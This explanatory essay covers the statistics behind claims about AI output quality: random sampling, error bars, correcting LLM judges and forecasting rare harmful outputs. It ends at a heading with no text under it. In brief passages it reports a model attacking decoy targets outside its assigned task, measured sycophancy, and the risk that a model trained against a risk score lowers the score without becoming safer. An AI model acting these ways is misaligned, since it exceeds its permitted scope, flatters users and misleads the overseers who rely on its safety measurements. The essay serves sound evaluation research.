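# Aggregate claims about AI outputs that no one has read

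## What is claimed when nobody has read the outputs

An aggregate claim about AI outputs is a statement about what share of a large set of outputs is correct, safe or good. Developers publish such figures in the documents that accompany new models, and newspapers repeat them. Nobody has read most of the outputs these figures describe, so the claims are inferred from a sample that people did read, from another program's assessments, or from an automatic test. The methods come largely from older fields, including survey sampling, the statistics of medical screening, and measurement theory in the social sciences.

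In April 2026 The New York Times published a claim of this kind about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above the search results. The article, which also ran as The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), put their accuracy at 91%. Oumi, an AI start-up, had run 4,326 searches at the newspaper's request and had an AI model check the answers. The article applied the remaining 9% to the 5 trillion searches Google handles each year and estimated that there were tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

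Nobody could check a claim about all of ChatGPT's replies by reading them. By the middle of 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of usage research. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators needed 294 person-hours to label 1,952 factual claims, or about three minutes per annotator for each claim. If every message draws one reply containing a single claim to check, a conservative assumption, one person checking each claim at that rate would make one day's replies take 125 million hours to check, a full working day for more than 15 million people.

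Cost also discourages people from reading outputs. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), annotating 1,000 outputs cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with the language model o3-mini. Even an automated checker can cost more than the model that wrote the text if it has to look things up. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a misinformation article for 1.38 cents, while an automated fact-checker with web search spent 17.89 cents checking it, thirteen times as much. For the cheapest writing models, the ratio passed 100. Google faced a similar imbalance in its programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws in its open-source software. According to an opinion piece in Observer, it stopped taking most new submissions on 1 October 2026 because of a surge in automated reports, most of them invalid.

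### The parts of a claim

"91% are accurate" is short for something longer, and nobody can weigh it without knowing four things.

The population is the full set of outputs that the claim is about. Oumi took its searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built as a test. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that at least one AI model had failed each question in a pre-screening. A Google spokesman objected that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". He has a point. The figure for ordinary searches may well be higher than 91%, but Oumi did not measure it. The hourly total has even weaker support. Its arithmetic works only if every search returns an Overview, and an AI reporter remarked in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that the total is hard to pin down. Google's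 system can also give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart, so a list of questions does not determine the population, which has to be a set of answers.

The criterion is the rule for what makes an output correct, good or acceptable. Oumi applied two, asking whether the answer was right and whether the linked websites fully supported it. In October 2025, when the Overviews used Google's Gemini 2 model, 85% of answers were right, and 37% of those right answers lacked full support. In February 2026, with Gemini 3, the figures were 91% and 56%. Between the two rounds of searches, the Overviews therefore improved if an answer only had to be right, but got worse if it also had to be fully supported, because the share of answers meeting both criteria fell from about 54% to about 40%.

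A reference label is the verdict that analysts treat as true for one output. It usually comes from a reader, meaning a person competent to apply the criterion to a single output. Almost anyone with a good source can judge an answer to a trivia question, but very few people can judge a research proof. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten specialist problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it conceded that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

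Reference labels are less reliable than the name suggests. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had a language model with web access look for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, and had people assess the same claims independently. The two agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the model tended to catch errors the people had missed. If so, the people's verdicts were poor reference labels, and the inspectors' opinions were the real reference. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes a related problem in studies that test automated judges against SummEval, a collection of human ratings of news summaries. One study added irrelevant material to the original raters' definition of "fluency", another wrote its own definition, and a third gave none, so it is unclear what agreement with the human ratings would mean.

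The size of a reported improvement also depends on what is counted. OpenAI's chart for the GPT-5 test, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives two fair summaries of the same test, one counting claims and the other counting responses. gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and its predecessor o3 got 12.7% wrong, a drop of 65%. The share of responses with at least one major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% for o3, a drop of 78%.

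### Three grounds for a number

Readers can label a random sample of the outputs, and analysts can use the labels to estimate the overall rate of bad outputs. The estimate has a margin of error and does not identify which unread outputs are bad. A rare failure may not appear in the sample.

An automated judge is a program, usually a language model, that gives each output a verdict, and it can cover the whole population. Oumi used its own judge, HallOumi. But a judge's verdicts alone cannot show how often it errs or in which direction.

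A machine can check some outputs by fixed rules, without relying on opinion. Programmers run tests on code, and mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Tests don't show how the code behaves in cases that nobody thought to test. A Lean check confirms that the formal statement has been proved, but not that it is the theorem people care about. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which a model had produced the arguments and then put each into Lean. It released a far larger batch of proofs in October, which belongs with the other case reports. For the August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* finds that a human checker has to compare twelve formal statements with the intended results instead of reading 249 pages of argument. That is much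 less work, but it still requires somebody competent to read the twelve statements.

### A worked example

Suppose a system writes 100,000 answers. Reading them at three minutes each would take one person 5,000 hours, about two and a half working years, so an automated judge grades them and accepts 60%. Suppose also that exactly half the answers are good, though nobody running the judge can see this.

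| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Bad answers | 15,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The person running the judge sees only the bottom row. The 60% there is the pass rate, the share of outputs that the judge accepts. The true rate, here 50%, is the share that meet the criterion according to the reference labels. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge accepts, here 0.9 (45,000 of 50,000). Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge rejects, here 0.7 (35,000 of 50,000). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity to illustrate their analysis in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

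The judge passes 15,000 bad answers and fails 5,000 good ones, so it passes 10,000 too many, and the pass rate is ten percentage points too high. An analyst who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the 60% to 50%, but estimating them takes a sample of outputs that have both a judge's verdict and a reference label.

People often describe a judge by a single agreement figure, as OpenAI did with its 75%, but that figure doesn't determine how far the judge's pass rate is from the true one. The judge in the table agrees with the reference labels on 80,000 of 100,000 answers. If its two error rates were swapped, giving a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, it would still agree on 80,000, but it would accept 35,000 good answers and 5,000 bad ones, for a pass rate of 40%. The true pass rate is 50%, so the original judge's estimate is ten points too high and the swapped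 judge's is ten points too low.

### A set and an item

Of the 60,000 answers the judge accepts, 45,000 (75%) are good. Someone who has one accepted answer and knows nothing else about it can reasonably put the odds that it is good at 75%, but can't tell whether it is one of the 15,000 bad ones. The Star describes a user who searched for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's Overview linked to the right website, which listed him, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction. A user who knew only the 91% average could not have told that this answer was wrong.

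The three-in-four odds also depend on the share of good answers in this set. If a judge with the same error rates graded 100,000 answers of which only 10,000 were good, it would accept 9,000 good answers and 27,000 bad ones, so only 25% of the answers it accepted would be good.

The rate for a whole set of outputs can also be far from the rate for the kind of question a given person asks. Saturn, a British firm that builds tools for financial advisers, commissioned a test in which a paraplanner (a specialist who prepares financial advice) asked 18 AI models 121 money questions, five times each. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, the 17 current models got 43% right overall, but 54% on simple questions and 12% on hard, multi-step ones. The wrong answers sounded just like the right ones, so a customer with a hard question had little reason to suspect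 that the average did not apply.

A machine check, by contrast, gives a verdict on each item. If Lean accepts a proof, that proof has passed, however many others fail. The remaining doubt is about exactly what was proved.

### Where a claim can fail

The outputs that somebody examined may not represent the population in the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on conversations that the company picked for their difficulty, and on others that users had flagged for factual mistakes, with the warning that neither rate shows how often errors occur in ordinary use. Quoting either as ChatGPT's error rate would make the model look worse than it is. A test can also make a model look safer than it is. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted decoy targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4%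 of the time and Astra never did, but OpenAI notes that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, because the test covered only two planted services. Test results and real use can roughly agree, but OpenAI had to sample live responses to find that they did for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. In the GPT-5 tests, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on fixed prompts, and in a random sample of live responses the behaviour was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

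A criterion can also miss what matters. Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and her colleagues examined 107 answers about the American election that ChatGPT gave on 25 October 2024, few enough for people to read. Nearly 10% were inaccurate. In WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026), Jang argues for looking beyond this figure, because an answer with every fact right can still confuse a voter by leaving out important context. Saturn's criterion did count omissions, failing any answer that left out a number, time limit, rule or caution that a professional adviser would regard as indispensable. That is part of why its 43% looks so bad next to Oumi's 91%, and comparing the two numbers reveals very little about whether chatbots are worse at financial questions than at trivia.

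The judge can also be biased. Chehbouni and colleagues separate random errors, which make a measurement inconsistent from one run to the next, from systematic errors, which push it in one direction. More data helps only with random errors. If the judge in the worked example marked another 900,000 answers like those it had already marked, its pass rate would stay at 60% and only look more precise. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer, so its pass rate is 100% however many are correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether a score is raw or corrected and publish the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity with it.

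Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is right. *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini almost never declined to answer and was wrong on 75% of the questions, while the newer model declined 52% and was wrong on 26%. OpenAI published all of these figures. If it had published only accuracy, o4-mini would have looked better despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers.

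## Theory: what reading a random sample can establish

Suppose the people who run the system in the worked example ignore the automated judge. They read 500 of the 100,000 answers, picked at random by a computer, and find that 250 are good. Nobody has read the other 99,500, but the 500 are evidence about them because good and bad answers had the same chance of being picked.

If exactly half of the 100,000 answers are good, about 95% of random samples of 500 will contain between 228 and 272 good ones, or 45.6% to 54.4%. Someone who reports the share in the sample, plus or minus 4.4 percentage points, will therefore give a range that includes the true rate about 95 times in 100. Statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval. The 95% is the method's success rate over many samples, and any single interval either includes the true rate or misses it.

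### The margin of error

The margin comes from a short formula, in which p is the share of good answers in the sample and n is the number of answers in it:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true rate. When the sample is large, about 95% of samples have a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. With p = 0.5 and n = 500, the standard error is 2.24 points and the margin of error is 4.4 points.

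The formula does not include the population size, which matters only when people read a large part of the population. The margin then shrinks to about √(1 − n/N) of its usual size, where N is the population size. Reading 500 answers out of 1,000 gives a margin of 3.1 points. Reading 500 out of 100,000 gives 4.4, and so would reading 500 replies from a day on which ChatGPT writes 2.5 billion.

The margin of error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of answers read. Halving it to 2.2 points takes 2,000 readings instead of 500, and getting it down to one point takes about 9,600. At three minutes an answer, 500 readings take 25 hours and 9,600 take 480.

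Survey statisticians have long worked this way, but AI evaluators adopted the practice late. Miller (2024), of the AI company Anthropic, urged them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to treat a test as an experiment and to print the standard error beneath every score. Progress since then is hard to see. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a count that found only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

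Miller's analysis assumes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from an infinite "super-population" of possible questions. A company that samples its own logs does make a random draw, but most benchmarks contain questions that somebody wrote or chose, so the interval measures the sampling error of a random draw that didn't take place. The formula gives Oumi's 91%, from 4,326 searches, a margin of less than one point. That margin doesn't address Google's objection that people don't search for such questions.

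Showing that a new system beats an old one takes more readings than many people would guess. In an example with invented but plausible inputs, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. That figure already assumes that both systems answer the same questions, which reduces noise because both tend to get the same ones wrong.

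### When every answer in the sample is good

The formula fails when p is at or near 0 or 1. If all 500 answers are good, p is 1 and the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the population is certain to contain no bad answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real test with 20 questions. (The "CLT" is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) They also simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, intervals that should have included the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend standard alternatives such as Wilson's interval, which work properly in small samples.

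A clean sample does support a weaker claim. If a share b of the answers is bad, one randomly drawn answer is acceptable with probability 1 − b, and 500 in a row are acceptable with probability (1 − b)^500. This probability is 5% when b is about 0.6%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small b, the logarithm of 1 − b is about −b, so 500 × b ≈ 3. For a sample of n answers, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 clean readings, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 600 of the 100,000 answers are bad, but can't rule out 500 bad ones.

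The 0.6% is a one-sided upper limit. An exact two-sided interval extends to 0.74%, because only half of its 5% error allowance applies to the upper end.

The same arithmetic gives the number of readings needed for a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure at least once:

| True failure rate | Readings needed | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 hours |
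| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 150,000 hours |

These figures assume a population much larger than the sample. If the worked example's 100,000 answers contain exactly ten failures, about 26,000 readings are enough, because they cover about a quarter of the answers. Measuring the failure rate takes far more reading than finding one failure. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within a fifth of its value, readers need to find about 100 failures, which takes about a million readings.

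### Answers that come in groups

The formula assumes 500 separate draws. Evaluators are often tempted to sample in groups because reading ten answers about one contract takes less time than reading answers about ten contracts. Suppose the computer picks 50 groups at random and people read ten answers in each. Answers in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians express as a correlation between 0 and 1. If half of all answers are good and the correlation is 0.2, an answer has a 60% chance of being good when another answer in its group is good.

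Grouping multiplies the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) by a factor called the design effect. With m answers per group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The 1 is an answer's own variation, and each of the m − 1 other answers in its group adds ρ. With 10 answers per group and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 500 answers then give the same precision as 500/2.8, or about 179, independent ones, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 4.4 points to 7.3. If the answers in each group always succeeded or failed together, the 500 would give the same precision as 50 independent ones.

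A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. Miller ran Anthropic models on MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Adjusting for the groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error became 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions.

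Miller's adjustment estimates the correlation from the scores themselves and needs many groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small grouped tests and found that even adjusted intervals included the true rate less often than they should have. They suggest Bayesian methods, which can represent the groups directly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses models that divide the variation in scores among its sources and estimate how hard each question is.

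Evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing the 500 answers one at a time from all 100,000. The original formula then holds even if answers in the population resemble one another. Readers spend more time on each answer this way, but that may be worthwhile when the correlation is high.

Repeated answers to a single question are also a group. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so collecting more answers adds information, but with diminishing returns. In an example by Miller where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, six answers per question cut the variance by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Asking six times as many questions instead would cut it by five sixths.

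### Reading some kinds of answer more than others

A random sample does not have to give every output the same chance of being read. An evaluator can sample more heavily from the outputs most likely to be bad, as long as every output has some chance of being read and the evaluator knows that chance.

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 answers are about medicine. The evaluator draws 250 answers at random from the medical ones and 250 from the rest, a design known as stratified sampling. Readers find 100 bad answers in the medical group and 5 in the other. That makes 105 of the 500 answers sampled, or 21%, which is far too high an estimate for the population because medical answers make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the population.

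The remedy is to weight each reading by the inverse of its chance of selection, a method that Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, traces to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Each medical answer had a 1 in 40 chance, so it counts as 40 answers, while each of the others had a 1 in 360 chance and counts as 360. The estimate is 100 × 40 + 5 × 360 = 5,800 bad answers, or 5.8%, with a margin of about 1.7 points. A plain random sample of 500 would have a margin of about 2.0 points at that rate. However, five readings account for 1,800 of the 5,800 bad answers, and one more bad non-medical answer in the sample would add 360.

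Kim applies stratified sampling to a design in which a language model rates every output and experts read some of them to correct its ratings. In one example, the model predicts the experts' ratings well for one kind of output and badly for another, with 500 outputs of each kind. Experts who read 33 of the well-predicted outputs and 61 of the others get the same precision as 200 expert readings without the model. A poor split, with 150 readings of the well-predicted outputs and 45 of the others, takes 195 readings to reach that precision. But compared with reading the same fraction of both kinds, the best split saves at most about 13% of the readings in Kim's comparisons, and often much less.

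### Samples that support no rate

Weights cannot correct a sample if nobody knows how its outputs were selected. Kim criticises a common shortcut in which experts rate a convenience sample, meaning whatever outputs are easy to get. If the model's ratings agree well enough with the experts' ratings, evaluators then use the model's ratings alone.

A larger convenience sample doesn't help either. Suppose users of the system in the worked example flag 4% of the bad answers and 1% of the good ones. They flag 2,000 bad answers and 500 good ones, so an evaluator who reads all 2,500 finds that 80% are bad, although only 50% of all answers are. The margin formula would give only 1.6 points for this sample. Correcting the 80% requires the two flagging rates, and estimating those takes a random sample of unflagged answers.

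Hand-picked examples, unlike a random sample, can show what a system is able to produce but not how often it does so. One bad answer refutes the claim that the system never gives bad answers. Ten impressive answers are compatible with a true rate of 1% or 99%, since the person who chose them may have looked through ten answers or a thousand.

Readers can also turn a random sample into a convenience sample by skipping answers. If they set aside 50 of the 500 as too hard to judge, the share of good answers in the full sample could vary by ten points, depending on those 50. That range is wider than the original interval, and the hard answers are unlikely to be as good as the rest. Even if readers label every answer, the interval is calculated as if every label were correct, and readers often disagree.

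### Stopping when the result looks good

The 95% holds for one interval from a sample whose size the evaluator fixed in advance. If the evaluator instead reads in equal batches and updates the interval after each one, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 14% with five batches and about 19% with ten. An evaluator who stops at the first interval that supports the desired claim is therefore more likely to report one that misses the true rate. If the true rate is exactly 50%, an evaluator who keeps reading and checking indefinitely will eventually get an interval entirely above 50%.

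Discarding a disappointing sample and drawing another can hide a problem. If 0.6% of the outputs are bad, a random sample of 500 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. A developer who draws ten such samples has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no bad outputs, and if the published report includes only that sample, outsiders can't detect the problem.

The evaluator can choose the sample size before reading anything, or plan to check the results several times and use a wider interval each time. With five 99% confidence intervals, the chance that any of them misses the true rate is at most 5%, but the margin of error after 500 readings grows from 4.4 points to 5.8. Some intervals remain valid however often the evaluator checks, but they are wider still.

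### Failures too rare to find by reading

If a service handles billions of requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means thousands of failures every day, yet almost no sample of practical size would contain one. Researchers have tried making failures more common in the test and weighting the results to correct for this. They have also tried measuring how close the system comes to failing and extrapolating from that.

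Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took the weighting route. They started by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the likeliest word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one. (An automated judge, not a reader, decided what was harmful.)

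To avoid so much sampling, they altered each model's internal activations to make it more likely to comply, and sampled from the altered version. They then weighted every answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. This is the same inverse weighting used in stratified sampling, and it works because the probabilities can be computed from the models. Estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers.

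However, the check could not confirm the smallest estimates, because it left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the estimate for a request holds only for its exact wording. For example, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated chance below one in a million of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4. With the most effective of 25 innocent rewordings, the chance was 19%.

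*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small test to larger numbers of prompts. Each prompt has a probability p of producing the bad behaviour, which can be tiny but above zero even when no bad answer has appeared. The researchers converted p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise by roughly equal steps each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They therefore fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

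Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2, which corresponds to a p of about 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, or a p of about 1.1%. The line then rises by half a point for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Extending it gives a score of −1 for one prompt in 10,000, or a p of about 7%, and −0.5 for one in 100,000, or about 19%. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore be used to predict a serious failure that did not occur in the test.

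The main test covered 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. It used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output, usually one specific sentence, among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that estimated the probabilities by sampling whole answers, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

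The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last observed score and that the test prompts include the kinds that will cause the worst failures later. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out both assumptions and shows how each can fail. If the scores follow a bell curve, for instance, the line bends and the forecast is too high. If the test is missing a rare kind of prompt that causes severe failures, the forecast is too low. In one of the paper's constructed examples, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, so the line fitted to it gave no information about the attacks, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

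They then tested the forecast on real chatbot prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each question by giving a single model the same instructions, so their prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts. That may explain why their forecasts were more accurate. They did not test what happens when the prompts change between evaluation and deployment, and their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, far short of billions of requests.

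Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores fall on a line. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third and barely changed the model. But the training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, and they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

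## Theory: correcting an automated judge with a sample that people have read

People can estimate the true pass rate to within 4.4 percentage points by reading 500 of the worked example's 100,000 answers. That estimate doesn't use the automated judge's verdicts on all 100,000, which carry some information about the 99,500 answers that nobody read. If the judge also grades the 500 that people have read, the evaluator has a labelled sample, meaning outputs with both a judge's verdict and a reference label, and can use it to correct the judge's 60% pass rate.

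### From the pass rate back to the true rate

The judge accepts good answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and bad ones at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. The pass rate combines the two:

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a simpler form:

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

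Here J is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It equals the judge's acceptance rate for good answers minus its acceptance rate for bad ones, in this case 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often, since its verdicts then don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

For this judge, the pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × the true rate. A system with no good answers would pass 30% of the time, and a flawless one would pass only 90%. The two rates are equal at 75%. As Lee and colleagues point out, such a judge makes weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse. It also shrinks differences, so raising the true rate from 50% to 60% raises the pass rate by only six points.

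Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

With the example's numbers, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.5, so the corrected rate is 50% instead of 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test, and statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

The correction's weak point is that dividing by J magnifies errors in the pass rate. A one-point error becomes 1.7 points in the estimate when J is 0.6, and ten points when J is 0.1. The estimate can also fall outside the possible range. A pass rate of 27% from this judge would give an estimated true rate of −5%, which Lee and colleagues round up to zero.

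### How precise the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates too. Suppose the 500 labels divide evenly, and the judge accepts 225 of the 250 good answers and rejects 175 of the 250 bad ones. The estimated sensitivity is 0.9, give or take 3.7 points, and the estimated specificity is 0.7, give or take 5.7. Lee and colleagues carry both uncertainties into the margin of error:

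margin = (1.96 / J) × √( P(1 − P)/N + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b + T² × Se(1 − Se)/g )

P is the pass rate, T is the corrected true rate, Se is the sensitivity, Sp is the specificity, N is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the labelled sample. The three terms under the root are 0.0000024, 0.00021 and 0.00009. The first is tiny because N is large. The margin is 5.7 points, and almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

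That is worse than the 4.4 points the evaluator would get by ignoring the judge and counting the good answers among the 500. Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy on good answers and on bad ones. It does not use the proportion of good answers in the sample (250 of 500), which is itself a direct estimate of the true rate.

To compute their interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that a judge with no mistakes in a small sample doesn't appear perfect. They tested the interval at 21 true rates, simulating 10,000 evaluations at each, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels per evaluation. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every one. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21.

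They also work out when the correction beats plain counting. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favorable case, when half the answers are good. A judge with 90% on both measures helps when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. With 95% on both, the range is 6% to 94%. The researchers compared seven judges with these thresholds using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers. None of the seven beat plain counting, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on AlpacaEval, which they treat as an easier task.

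An evaluator who can choose how many good and bad outputs go into the labelled sample can narrow the interval a little. According to Lee and colleagues, the ratio of bad outputs to good ones should be about (1/P − 1) × √κ, where κ is the judge's error rate on bad outputs divided by its error rate on good ones. The evaluator estimates κ from a pilot of perhaps ten outputs of each kind. In the example, the ratio is 0.67 × √3, or 1.15, which means 268 bad answers and 232 good ones. This reduces the margin from 5.7 points to 5.6.

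The rule matters more when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. If 95% of the answers were good, the margin would be 5.9 points with an even split and 4.7 with the rule. However, Lee and colleagues derived the rule for nearly perfect judges. With this judge, a plain random sample containing about 25 bad answers would give a slightly smaller margin, 4.5 points.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

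A different correction uses all the information in the labels. Write 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and do the same for the judge's verdicts. The judge's error on an answer is its verdict minus the reference label, which is +1 for a bad answer that it accepts, −1 for a good answer that it rejects, and 0 when the two agree. Because averages subtract, the following holds across the whole population:

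true rate = pass rate − average error

In the example there are 15,000 errors of +1 and 5,000 of −1, so the average error is +0.10 and the true rate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Subtracting the average error gives the true rate for any judge, however bad.

A random sample of 500 answers gives an estimate of the average error over all 100,000. A typical sample will contain 75 bad answers that the judge accepted and 25 good ones that it rejected, for an average error of (75 − 25)/500 = 0.10. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) builds a general method on this idea. For averages, the method is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have long used. The paper extends the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

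The margin now depends on the variance of the errors instead of the variance of the labels. The labels have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The errors are non-zero for 20% of the answers and average 0.10, so their variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.19/500), or 3.8 points. The sampling error in the pass rate adds almost nothing to it.

So the judge now helps, but the calculation also shows how it can hurt. If the errors vary more than the labels do, subtracting them adds noise, and the evaluator would do better without the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

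estimate = share of good labels + λ × (pass rate on everything − pass rate in the labelled sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it is the readers' count alone. When the labelled sample is random, the term in brackets averages zero, so any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate and the choice of λ affects only the precision.

Suppose that by chance the judge accepts 64% of the labelled sample but only 60% of the population. The sample probably contains too many good answers, so the readers' count is probably too high. In the worked example, 75% of accepted answers are good and so are 12.5% of rejected ones, so each accepted answer that takes the place of a rejected one adds 0.625 good answers on average. The four extra points of accepted answers have therefore inflated the readers' count by about 2.5 points. The evaluator should subtract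 that amount, whereas ordinary prediction-powered inference subtracts all four points.

The best weight is therefore 0.625, which reduces the margin to 3.5 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, no method using the same labels and verdicts can be more precise than the best-weighted version without further assumptions. They also prove that the unweighted version is more precise than Rogan-Gladen.

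Evaluators must also estimate the weight, which is risky with few labels. Arawjo's evalstats software shrinks the estimated weight to keep it stable, which loses some precision when the judge is very good. The software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition.

This table gives the margins for 500 labels drawn at random, first for the worked example and then for a stronger system graded by the same judge:

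| Method | 50% of answers are good | 95% of answers are good |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | ±4.4 points | ±1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.7 | ±4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.8 | ±2.8 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 | ±1.8 |

For the stronger system, both simpler corrections are worse than not using the judge, and PPI++ improves on the readers' count by about a tenth of a point.

### Why a mediocre judge saves so little reading

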